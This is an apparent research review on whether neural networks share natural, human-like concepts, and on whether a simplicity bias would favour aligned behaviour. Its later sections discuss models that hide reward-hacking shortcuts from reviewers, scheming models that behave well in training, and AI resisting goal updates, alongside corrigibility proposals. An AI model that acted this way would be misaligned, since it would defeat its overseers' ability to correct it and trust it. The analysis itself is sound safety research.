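*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about what networks would be converging to. According to EPFL, the neighbourhoods that survive the correction put cars near other cars and animals near other animals. This suggests shared categories, but the results of Gröger and colleagues and of You and colleagues are about geometry, and neither group tested whether two networks both had a particular concept in usable form.

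### Agreement that comes from failure

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether language models with similar representations also reason in similar ways. They gave 800 problems to 16 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. A quarter of the problems were school mathematics, and the rest tested science, common sense and common misconceptions. In each model, they found the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly, and treated it as the point of decision.

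The average CKA between models fell from 0.875 before the decision to 0.274 afterwards. Usama and Chang inferred that the models take in problems in similar ways but solve them differently.

Usama and Chang also found that models' representations were more similar on problems that most models got wrong. In a core group of 14 models, CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. If models became alike by representing reality accurately, we would expect the opposite. Mathematics did show the opposite pattern, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggested that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

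The 0.875 is not good evidence that training makes models alike. In a separate comparison, untrained models with random parameters had an average CKA of 0.864, while trained models had 0.612. Usama and Chang also used CKA without Gröger and colleagues' correction, and models of this size typically represent each input with more than 1,000 values, which is a lot for a comparison using 800 problems.

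Width can't explain the drop after the decision, because a model generally has the same width at every layer. But the last layers prepare a prediction over the model's own vocabulary, so differences between models there could have little to do with reasoning. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers elsewhere in the paper, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. They measured everything at the last word of the problem, before the model had written anything, so the experiment doesn't cover reasoning that a model writes out.

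One of their tests does concern a shared concept, whether a model will answer correctly. They trained a classifier to predict this from one model's representation, then applied it to the other models. The classifier was right 66% of the time, about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information from a model changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of its answers, depending on the procedure. The models therefore share a little information about correctness and make little use of it. An unused concept could still help a simplicity penalty if fine-tuning could easily connect it to the output, but here there is little shared information to connect.

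Networks can also produce the same output while working very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compared small networks that each generate a single picture. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the others learned to reproduce the same pictures through ordinary training. The evolved networks tended to represent each feature of the picture in one place, separate from the others. The trained networks had what the paper calls fractured, entangled representations, in which the machinery for one feature is scattered and mixed with the machinery for others. This result may not carry over to language models, because a network that learns only one picture is under much less pressure to reuse its concepts. But it does show that correct output is not enough to establish that a network has convenient concepts.

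*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka et al., 2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took molecules as strings of text, and others used the positions of atoms in space. Despite these different inputs and different training data, the models had very similar representations of small molecules. Models that predict the forces between atoms also became more alike as they improved.

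But on structures very different from their training data, nearly all the models collapsed onto representations that carried little information. Usama and Chang's result for hard problems may have a similar cause. Networks that can't tell inputs apart will represent them in similar ways, so a high similarity score could mean that both networks have captured the relevant information about the inputs or that neither has.

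### Shared concepts without similar geometry

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built an artificial world from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, so the relevant concept was known in advance. Park gave the networks no coordinates, only code names for the cities and the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as how far apart two cities are or whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others.

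Networks that learned a single task arranged the cities very differently. Distance questions produced threads, angle questions produced a curved sheet, and compass questions produced scattered fragments. Even networks that learned the same task from different random starting points varied substantially. Yet for most tasks, Park could recover the cities' coordinates from the representation by taking weighted sums of its values.

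These networks shared the concept of location without having similar geometry. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two networks lack a common concept. Looking for a particular concept directly is a better way to find out whether a model has it.

Training on several tasks made the geometry of the networks' representations more similar, even when two networks had no tasks in common. This supports Huh and colleagues' claim that having more tasks leaves fewer suitable representations. Location is also a human concept, but Park's world contained nothing else to learn about, so the experiment doesn't show whether networks would pick out human concepts from a richer world.

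Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and used fine-tuning to add them to networks that had learned all seven tasks. Fine-tuning on some of the tasks kept the new cities from fitting into the existing map, and the networks generalised worse as a result. Developers who fine-tune a model towards the intended behaviour may face the same problem. Even if the model already has the right concept, fine-tuning may not get it to apply that concept to new cases.

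The question of whether systems that behave alike must be alike inside also has a mathematical version. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies transducers, which are simple models of a world that responds to actions. Given its hidden state and an action, a transducer produces an observation and a next state, possibly at random. For example, a transducer with two states can alternate between 0 and 1 when told to continue and stay where it is when told to wait. A transducer with four states can behave identically, and merging its duplicate states gives the two-state version.

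Cifuentes found that transducers with nearly the same behaviour don't always simplify, even approximately, to a common version. Some simple behaviours can be produced by transducers with structures so different that no approximate mapping of this kind connects them. Linear transducers, whose states are vectors, do approximately simplify to a common version if their behaviours are close enough and each has the fewest dimensions that its behaviour allows. The error in the mapping is then at most proportional to the difference between the behaviours. With some further assumptions, a similar result holds for predictive transducers, in which the current state, action and observation determine the next state.

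Like the theorem about natural latents, these results apply to networks only if the networks contain a particular structure, in this case linear transducers. Earlier experiments found some evidence of predictive states in trained networks, but Cifuentes knew of none that had found linear transducers. If networks do contain them, the results would establish a shared structure of states, which is closer to a shared concept than similar geometry is. They wouldn't establish that people use the same states. The results also apply to minimal transducers, so a network with many redundant states might contain the common structure only in a form that takes work to extract.

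### Evidence about human concepts

The most direct comparisons with human concepts use categories or judgements that come from people. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) review several in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. In one, Schnaus and colleagues matched a vision model's categories with a language model's words using only the relations among pictures and the relations among words, without any examples of which picture goes with which word. In a small test with ten categories, they matched up to 100% correctly. A more practical version labelled 51.1% of the pictures correctly in a standard ten-category collection, where guessing would get 10%.

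In this experiment, the geometry is evidence of human concepts, because it was enough to work out which group of pictures was "cat" and which was "ship". But people chose the ten categories beforehand, so the experiment shows only that both kinds of model can accommodate those categories. A model could do so and also have thousands of other categories that no person uses.

Du and colleagues compared models with people more directly, using 4.7 million judgements about which of several objects was the odd one out. The judgements covered 1,854 objects and came from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. Du and colleagues derived 66 dimensions from each source's judgements that accounted for its choices. The models' dimensions were mostly easy to interpret (one was "animal-related") and corresponded well with the human ones.

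This is the best evidence here that models have human concepts, at least for everyday objects. It is weak evidence that these concepts are natural, because both models learned from human writing. Ramidi and Scharp accept that different systems share a structure but reject the conclusion that this structure is a fundamental feature of reality. All the available data comes from human activity on Earth, and the shared structure may reflect that origin.

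Agreement on ordinary inputs can also conceal a difference. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses image classifiers that recognise apples as reliably as people do, but confidently label an apple a toaster after a change to the picture that people barely notice. Fort and colleagues reduced this difference by giving a classifier several versions of each picture at different resolutions and requiring its answers to be consistent. Fooling the new classifier took changes that made sense to people. To make it label a cloud a mountain, for instance, an attacker had to add a dark outline and use the white of the cloud as snow.

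Both classifiers learned from pictures on the internet, but producing a human concept of "mountain" also required a constraint on the architecture. A simplicity penalty could have the same problem if it selected behaviour that relied on the model's own concept of what people want. The behaviour would look right on ordinary inputs, but strong optimisation could find cases where that concept differs from the human one.

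### Observers with different senses and goals

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that two systems have similar representations to the extent that they develop under similar constraints. An animal's Umwelt is the world as that animal perceives it, which depends on its senses, body, needs and surroundings. Bees see ultraviolet light but not red, so they see markings on flowers that people can't. A network's architecture, training data and objective give it an Umwelt too.

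Bosch and colleagues contrast this with the view that all capable systems approach one best representation, which predicts that any remaining differences between them are random errors. Bosch and colleagues instead expect many differences to be systematic and useful. They point out that mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor while people have three, and that image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. Better performance also doesn't always make a network's representations more like a brain's.

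These examples are evidence against the strong claim that capable systems end up with identical representations. They are weaker evidence against the useful abstraction hypothesis, which allows different observers to select different concepts from a limited set. Bosch and colleagues also accept that some concepts may be universal. For example, echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers can all reveal that a solid object is in the way.

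Researchers disagree about how many of a model's concepts come from conditions it happens to share with people. Huh and colleagues' result for colour may be an example of this influence. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes respond to roughly those parts of the spectrum, so a model that learns from photographs shares part of the human Umwelt before training begins. Bosch and colleagues expect that a bee with more brain capacity and more data would still not develop human representations.

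*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a similar view but emphasizes efficiency more. Any system has limited memory and computing power, so it benefits from compressing its observations, for instance by treating an apple as one object. The post therefore predicts that aliens would have concepts of arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects, and probably of containers, paths and obstacles if they were about our size. It predicts that they would share concepts such as chairs, money and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

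One commenter replied that the important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, are nearly universal, so observers with different senses should still share many abstractions, even if each also had some of its own. The theorem about natural latents can't settle whether they would, because it covers only observers who already make the same predictions about the same things. A good test would use capable learners with unusual sensors and no data from people, and the experiments on language and vision models fall far short of this.

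Both sides can expect a language model trained on human writing to have concepts that largely overlap with human ones on subjects people write about. They differ on how well the overlap will last. If economy and prediction are enough to produce a concept, later training for some other goal should leave it mostly unchanged. Otherwise, that training could change the concept, and behaviour that used to be simple for the model might stop being simple.

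## Whether human values, honesty and corrigibility are natural concepts

Most of the evidence for shared concepts comes from everyday objects, colours and places. An aligned model would have to track things that are much harder to point at, such as what people value, whether its own reports are true, and whether people can still correct it. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* is the best-known attempt to extend the hypothesis to human values.

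### Alignment by default

Wentworth distinguishes learning human values from pointing to them. Any model that predicts people well enough must contain the information about what they value, because that information is in the people themselves. But to make a system pursue those values, developers must also specify which part of the model represents them, and Wentworth considers this the hard part.

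He then argues that training for prediction will make values easy to find. One objection is that human values are a messy collection of heuristics that happened to help people's ancestors reproduce, so no short summary should capture them. Wentworth replies that trees are just as messy, yet the concept "tree" summarises everything about one tree that is relevant to distant trees. He thinks "human" is a natural concept for the same reason. The concept of a tree contains separate pieces of information, such as its branching pattern, and he expects human values to be a similar piece of the concept of a human.

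Next, developers fine-tune the model on data about what people want. A standard result in learning theory shows how much a simple encoding could help. To choose among 2ᵏ candidate functions, a learner needs at most

$$\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

correctly labelled random examples to have an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With both set at 1%, a function that takes 10,000 bits to specify needs about 690,000 examples. If the model's existing concepts reduce that to 50 bits, about 3,900 are enough.

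Real data about what people want is always a proxy, so some labels will be wrong. Wentworth's plan depends on the data being too noisy for the model to learn the process that produced it. He expected most training objectives to be too far from human values for this to work. Developers would have to try several objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, which favours systems that merely look good. Wentworth thought the plan was most likely to fail in this way.

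If it worked, the system could help align its successors. Wentworth put the chance of success at about 10% in the short term and thought it might be half that in the long term.

Wentworth later said that almost everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs. He was confident that the inputs are natural, meaning that people care about trees, cars and other people rather than quantum fields or random sets of atoms. He said that his 70% estimate was for this claim together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that he had since raised it to at least 85%. He was much less sure that values themselves are natural, because cultures disagree about values far more than about what counts as a tree. In the essay, however, the 70% is his estimate that human values have a simple encoding. The 85% is for a weaker claim, so it doesn't show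 that he became more confident in the original one.

Human values can be complex even if they depend only on natural concepts. Suppose that 20 natural yes-or-no concepts describe any situation, and that a person's values label each situation acceptable or unacceptable. If the label depends on whether a weighted sum of the 20 answers is positive, and each weight takes 8 bits, the values take 160 bits to specify. If the labels follow no pattern, specifying the values takes 2²⁰ bits, or about a million, one for each combination of answers. Real values presumably fall somewhere in between, and the natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't determine where.

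### Human values

The main reason to expect a model to have a compact concept of human values is that such a concept helps predict people. People pursue goals, at least roughly, so a model can predict their behavior much more efficiently by representing those goals. This may even apply to the values people would reach after more thought. Knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps someone predict students' mistakes, and representing what people are trying to express might similarly help a model predict their confused statements about their values.

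Evolution also provides some evidence that human values are a natural concept. Human moral instincts look like adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, which would explain why different cultures have similar ideas of good behaviour. Intelligent insects that lived in colonies of close relatives might not share these ideas. But a language model learns from human writing, so it could acquire them even if they are natural only for creatures like us.

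Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) guessed that their main disagreement was whether natural abstraction holds. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI. He expects larger differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, because it depends on who is trying to understand. An AI with nothing like human effort may have no matching concept.

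Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. For instance, people care about their own happiness and pain, and about having some control over their futures. One answer is that an AI can learn reflective concepts from the outside, just as a person could learn what an extraterrestrial species finds easy. This seems right, but it doesn't make the concepts short to describe. People can use their own reactions to judge what another person would find painful, whereas an AI without those reactions has to store a description of them.

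Wentworth expects that if a faithful translation of human concepts is very long in an AI's internal language, training would need very high precision to instil it. He put the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about natural abstraction at about 10–20%.

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, made two objections that apply even if models learn many human concepts. One is that there are often several equally good ways to model the world, especially people and their values. For example, a man who keeps buying cigarettes but says he wants to quit may lack willpower, or want different things at different times, or want to keep smoking and have others think he is trying to quit. With suitable details, each account can predict everything he does, but they have different implications for whether a helpful assistant should order him more cigarettes.

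*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others, so learners may settle on a minimal model that captures what the various models of human values have in common. The post tentatively suggests that such a model would be safe to optimise. The cigarette example makes this doubtful, because the three accounts have the man's behaviour in common but differ on what he wants.

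Steiner's other objection, in *Take 5* (2022), is that once a network has found one way to solve a problem, training puts little pressure on it to learn a second, because a second wouldn't improve its score. Which concept the network learns may then depend on its starting parameters. Steiner distinguishes concepts that are useful to many agents from those that a task can't be done without. Developers can tell from the loss whether a network has learned an indispensable concept, but Steiner suspects that these are concepts like "discrete object" and that human values aren't among them.

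A commenter on Steiner's post proposed a standard between the two, under which natural abstractions are those that systems shaped by local selection pressures converge on. This definition incorporates the laziness but leaves open whether human values qualify. Steiner also thought that regularisation could reduce laziness, though it would often make a network lose its earlier solution once it found a better one. But a penalty on complexity could well increase laziness. If a crude concept of what people want fits the training data, the penalty makes the network even less likely to add a better one.

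### Separating preferences from irrationality

People often fail to get what they want, so anyone who infers preferences from behaviour must also decide which behaviours are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that favouring simple explanations can't settle this.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Together these produce the person's policy π, a complete specification of what they do in every situation:

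$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer who knows π perfectly still has to split it into p and R. Any R at all is possible, because some planner produces π whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call some of the resulting explanations degenerate:

| Planner and reward | What the person wants | How the person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Follows π regardless of any preferences |
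| Greedy planner, reward for following π | To do exactly what they do | Always takes the best immediate action |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for following π | To do anything else | Always takes the worst immediate action |

Each of these explanations is at most slightly longer than the shortest one. Given any planner and reward that produce π, a short program can apply the planner to the reward to get π, then build a degenerate pair from it. If the shortest explanation takes 1,000,000 bits and this conversion takes 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

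The same behavior also fits an explanation in which the person's values are reversed and their planner acts against those values. A strong chess player could be described as someone who wants to win and plays well, or as someone who wants to lose but is terrible at choosing losing moves. The second description is only slightly longer, but a system that relied on it to help the player would help them lose.

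Armstrong and Mindermann have a weaker case for their other claim, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture. Their evidence is that judgements of rationality vary across cultures and individuals, that biases have many precise details, and that nobody has found a simple method for making the split. In a later talk, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be like "humans are fully rational".

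A critic replied that the reasonable explanation could be both very complex and the shortest way to produce the behaviour. Human behaviour comes from a complicated brain, so any explanation of it will be long. The critic also thought that the same argument would rule out simplicity as a guide to physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, and these also allow degenerate explanations, such as an empty universe with a law that lists everything that will ever happen.

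Armstrong answered that the split between preferences and biases feels simple to people because they have a built-in theory of other minds, which is very hard to write as code. He also pointed out that the mirror image remains a problem even if the critic is right about the degenerate pairs. Another commenter added that physics probably runs on simple laws, but people probably don't have a reward function in their heads that drives their behavior.

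The critic is right that the conjecture needs better support, but the mirror image alone is a problem for a complexity penalty. If the extra reversal takes 10 bits and λ is 0.001, it adds only 0.01 to the loss. An estimate of complexity that is off by more than 10 bits could even give the mirror image the smaller penalty.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and when they are being irrational, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone. This is compatible with Wentworth's approach. A language model has been trained on many human judgements about other people's wants and mistakes, so it may already represent the distinction people draw between the two. More text doesn't avoid the theorem's limit, since everything people say is part of π, but a few training examples could be enough to pick out that distinction. Treating human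 judgements as the right ones to use would still require an assumption besides simplicity.

### Truth and honesty

Truth seems more likely than human values to be a natural concept. A model can use one representation of the world to predict a news report, a laboratory result and a conversation about either. Because true claims tend to fit together, they need fewer separate descriptions than false beliefs do. Truth also depends less on human instincts than values do, which makes it more like Yudkowsky's example of electrons.

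There is also direct evidence for a shared representation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied small language models from Google, Meta and Mistral. In each family they found that two directions separated true statements from false ones. They described the part of the representation that depends on truth as

$$\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G tracks truth in both kinds of statement, while t_P reverses under negation.

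This explains why earlier classifiers that worked on "Paris is in France" could fail on "Paris is not in Spain". For example, if t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2, a classifier trained only on affirmative statements will learn their sum. Its score is 5τ for affirmative statements but −3τ for negated ones, so it misclassifies every negated statement. Training on both kinds of statement separates the two directions, and the resulting classifier was about 94% accurate.

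Later tests were less uniform. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao et al., 2025) found that some models had no consistent truth direction, but that more capable models represented truth more consistently, especially under negation. Classifiers trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of them and on question answering. This is roughly what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. But Usama and Chang's classifier for whether a model would answer correctly barely transferred between models, so models that represent true statements in the same way may not represent their own reliability in the same way.

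All such tests require researchers to know which statements are true, so a direction that tracks what educated people believe, or what reliable documents assert, would pass nearly as well as one that tracks truth. Both are natural concepts too, and they are often more useful than truth for predicting text, because people write what they believe. They differ from truth on questions that people can't check. Searches for truth without labels can also find these concepts instead.

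An honest speaker says what it believes, so a concept of honesty has to include the speaker's own beliefs as well as the truth. A model could represent the truth about Paris without having a compact representation of "what I take to be true". Honesty is therefore a reflective concept in Yudkowsky's sense, though developers may not need the model to have that concept. A direct translator only has to connect the model's representation of the world to its answers, and that connection could be simple even if the model has no concept of honesty.

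### Corrigibility

A corrigible AI accepts correction from the people responsible for it, including changes to its goals and being shut down. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that corrigibility has a simple core. He says a corrigible agent treats itself as a flawed tool and focuses on empowering its principal (the person it answers to) to fix its mistakes. He thinks obedience, caution, transparency and willingness to be shut down all follow from this.

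*Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a summary of his proposal, argues that corrigibility is simple and natural enough that developers can probably train an AI to have it. A corrigible AI would also avoid much of the problem of cultural disagreement, since it would not need to know which values are right. According to Wentworth, Yudkowsky has some hope that corrigibility is natural enough to translate into the concepts of a very alien mind.

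Yet Yudkowsky also calls corrigibility heavily reflective. To be corrigible, an AI has to represent its own flaws and its influence over the people who might correct it. It also has to distinguish informing its principal from manipulating them, which is hard without some idea of what people value. One reader of Harms's account objected that it explains why each property of corrigibility would be useful, but not why the properties belong to one concept. If they don't, a model has to learn each one separately.

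Formal work suggests that some versions of corrigibility are short to write down. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent updates to its goal without losing any reward, and at each step it takes the action with the highest prediction. Because the prediction is made as if no update will happen, the agent gains nothing by resisting one. Hudson got corrigible behaviour this way in small simulated worlds and, by prompting, in language models. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of values and ranks the safety ones above performance. Developers must still train an accurate stand-in for each value, and much of the complexity could end up in those stand-ins.

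A short recipe isn't evidence that models learn the concept on their own or that training will select it. Hudson notes that many partly learned goals give an AI reasons to avoid further changes. For this reason, Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target for Reliable FMs*, propose making corrigibility a model's only objective. Training the model to pursue other goals as well would work against corrigibility. When Harms discussed the proposal with Robert Wiblin in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had tested it, so the claim that corrigibility has a simple core rested mostly on intuition.

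### Knowing a concept and pursuing it

A model could have a perfect concept of human values, truth or corrigibility and use it only to make predictions. Similarly, two chess opponents can share the same concept of a safe king while each wants the other's king to be unsafe. One commenter on Wentworth's comparison with Yudkowsky expected capable AIs to represent human values explicitly, but saw little reason for the AIs' own values to resemble them.

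A good concept of "things people dislike" can even help a model behave badly. If training rewards a shortcut when reviewers miss it and punishes it when they notice, a model with this concept can learn when to hide the shortcut. A scheming model, which behaves well in training to protect some other goal, would need the concept too.

Yudkowsky doubts that machine learning can reliably make a model pursue what developers want, even if the model has a short description of it. He suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed more about this than about whether the concepts translate. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this reliably either. He hopes instead that researchers will find the part of an AI that searches for plans and give it a new target directly. Natural concepts would make that target easier to write down, and the method wouldn't rely on a loss function to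 select it. Training with a simplicity penalty does rely on the loss function. If a model represents both "what people want" and "what people will notice", acting on one may be as simple as acting on the other, in which case the penalty wouldn't favor either.

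## What "simple" means for a trained network

Whether acting on "what people want" is simpler for a model than acting on "what people will notice" depends on the measure of simplicity. Researchers use several, and two of them can rank the same pair of behaviours in opposite orders.

### Description length

The description length of a behaviour is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. Always adding two to the last number has a shorter description length than adding two except at the 57th step, because the program for the second behaviour has to include the exception.

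The length also depends on the programming language. A translator lets programs in one general-purpose language run in another, so changing the language adds at most the length of the translator. This constant, which theorists often ignore, can easily be larger than the difference in length between two behaviours. If the translator in each direction is 1,000 bits long, a behaviour that is 20 bits shorter than an alternative in one language could be up to 1,980 bits longer in the other.

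The forum post *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* gives an example in which simplicity depends on the description language. A user asks a future voice assistant to "tell me a story". The assistant could copy a story from the internet or kidnap a great author and force them to write one. The post predicts copying, because the instructions for it are shorter. But it also notes that if the plans are described in the English the assistant understands, both have the same description, "tell me a story".

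The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined simplicity arguments in *Scheming AIs* (2023), thinks that people who discuss simplicity often assume "simplicity realism" without saying so. This is the view that simplicity is objective and that the various measures all capture it imperfectly. He grants that the measures often agree, but he doesn't want to rely on realism. The natural abstraction hypothesis would support a limited version of realism, restricted to subjects on which learners' concepts converge, because learners with the same concepts would find roughly the same things short to describe.

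Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses for a behaviour. Parameters are limited, so an algorithm that uses fewer of them leaves more for other things that increase reward. He finds this the most convincing reason to expect training to favour simplicity.

Computation time is a separate measure from program length. A program that factors a huge number by trying every possible divisor is short but impractically slow, while a table of stored answers is long but quick to use. Penalising length and penalising time can therefore push training in opposite directions.

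### The share of parameter settings

Another approach measures a behaviour's simplicity by the share of a network's possible parameter settings that produce it. A share of p corresponds to log₂(1/p) bits, so a behaviour counts as simpler when more settings produce it.

Take a tiny network with two yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and 0. It answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. Each w can be −1, 0 or 1, and b can be −0.5 or 0.5, which makes 18 settings:

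| Behaviour | Settings | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 4 | 2.2 |
| Always no | 4 | 2.2 |
| Yes if either input is yes, and nine other rules | 1 each | 4.2 |
| Yes only if both inputs are yes, and three other rules | 0 | Unavailable |

The constant answers are the simplest, as they would be on most measures. But "either" and "both" are about equally short in English, and this network can produce only one of them because b can't go low enough to produce the other. This measure of simplicity depends on the architecture, just as description length depends on the language.

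Several groups have studied larger networks with random parameters. *Bias towards simple functions* cites work by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis as suggesting that networks favour functions with short descriptions. Carlsmith cites similar evidence from Mingard about the random parameters that training starts from.

Part of this result is mathematically guaranteed. At most 1/p functions can each have a share of p or more, so a function with that share can be specified by its place in a list ordered from most to least common. That takes about log₂(1/p) bits, plus a description of the network. Common functions therefore have short descriptions, though some functions with short descriptions are rare, such as "both" in the tiny network. A commenter on the forum post found the guarantee uninteresting largely for this reason. The author replied that the interesting part was how close real cases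 often come to the limit.

Carlsmith also warns against "trivial simplicity", which means calling something simple just because it is probable. If "simple" means common among random settings, random networks favour simple functions by definition. The studies are informative because they compare how common a function is with a separate estimate of its complexity.

### The learning coefficient

Trained parameters are far from random, so a more useful count covers only settings close to the trained ones. This is the idea behind the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced. It comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical account of models in which many parameter settings can give the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the trained model's. As ε shrinks, and apart from a logarithmic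 factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{\kappa}$$

where κ is the coefficient and C is a constant. Each time ε halves, it takes about κ more bits to specify a setting that is good enough. A small κ means that many nearby settings work about equally well, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets as lower effective complexity. In a model with no redundant parameters, κ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks it is smaller.

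The coefficient measures complexity for one particular model. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) illustrates this with a model that has a single parameter w and blends two functions:

$$w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8)\, f_2(x)$$

The model produces f₁ only when w is very close to 1 or −1, and κ is 1/2. It produces f₂ when w is anywhere near zero, because w⁸ is less than 0.001 even when w is 0.4, and κ is 1/16. f₂ counts as simpler only because of its place in the formula, so swapping the two functions would reverse the result. The paper suggests that the coefficient may depend less on the choice of model among neural networks, but it leaves the question open.

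Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the coefficient to explain how a learner trades accuracy against complexity. With n training examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lower value of

$$n \times \text{loss} + \kappa \log n$$

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a κ of 50, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a κ of 100:

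| Training examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,561 | 1,921 |
| 100,000 | 11,576 | 11,151 |

The preference switches at about 54,500 examples because the loss term grows faster than the complexity term. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about cases where the simple solution is misaligned and the complex one is aligned. In such cases, a learner with too little data would settle on a simplified version of what its developers asked for, even if the data were perfect.

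These results are about Bayesian learners. It is only a hypothesis that ordinary training behaves similarly, with more training steps playing the role of more examples. Carroll and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained small transformers (the kind of network used in language models) on regression problems. The transformers first approached a general solution with a low coefficient, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks.

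Researchers have to estimate κ by sampling nearby parameters. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, checked such estimates on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's parameters more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated κ reached that point with less rounding. A straight line fitted this relationship over a wide range of training checkpoints, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

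The estimates depend heavily on how researchers configure the sampling, though, and nobody knows the true values for large transformers. In a simpler test with polynomials, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) obtained estimates below the theoretical values. The rounding test measures the complexity of a whole network, including what it has learned about unrelated subjects such as chemistry and French, so it is an imprecise way to compare two answers to the same review question.

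### Costs given what the model already knows

"Do what your developers want" and "say what the reviewer would conclude" would both be enormous programs if written from scratch. A pretrained model has already learned most of what either one needs, so the argument for a penalty depends on how much each behaviour adds (its conditional description length).

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it as

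$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \text{length of the shortest program that scores at least } \delta \text{ on task } T \text{ using } \theta$$

where θ is the model's parameters, which the program may use for free. They looked for short programs of several kinds, containing a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a set of extra parameters. Standard software libraries were free too.

Some of the programs were tiny. One, at 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte), raised the accuracy of the language model Olmo3-32B on school mathematics problems from under 30% to 72.2%. Most of the ability came from pretraining. The best accuracy reached with a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, was 67.6% when starting from pretrained parameters and 1.1% when starting from random ones.

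The last few points of performance can require a far longer program. Another model, SmolLM3, kept improving on the same task until its program reached about 50 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes. Similarly, a model might need little extra information to learn a rough version of the intended behaviour, but a great deal to get the hard cases right.

These figures are upper bounds, because a shorter program might exist. To show that the intended behaviour is simpler than a rival, we would also need a lower bound for the rival. The length of the shortest program is uncomputable, and failing to find a short program for the rival doesn't show that there isn't one.

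Carlsmith gives a rough argument that the differences are small. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion. Numbering them gives each a 50-bit label, which is enough to point to any concept, however complicated. Simple concepts might have shorter labels. If "pleasure" were number 15 and the Japanese aesthetic of wabi-sabi were number 125,355, their labels would take about 4 and 17 bits. But Carlsmith sees no strong reason to think models store concepts this way. At one parameter per bit, even a 50-bit label would use only one twenty-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

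If he is right, an added penalty would need extraordinary precision to detect the difference. The built-in bias might not detect it either.

### Counting bits

Suppose a pretrained model already represents 1,000 features, and fine-tuning has to select the ones that determine its answer. Specifying one feature takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the intended concept is a single feature and the rival needs three, they take about 10 and 30 bits to specify, ignoring the bits needed to say how the three combine. If each extra bit halves a behaviour's prior probability, the intended behaviour starts out about a million times as probable as the rival.

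If the model has no single feature for the intended concept and must build it from 20 others, specifying it takes 200 bits, and a simplicity bias favors the rival by 170 bits. That could happen even if all 20 features were natural concepts.

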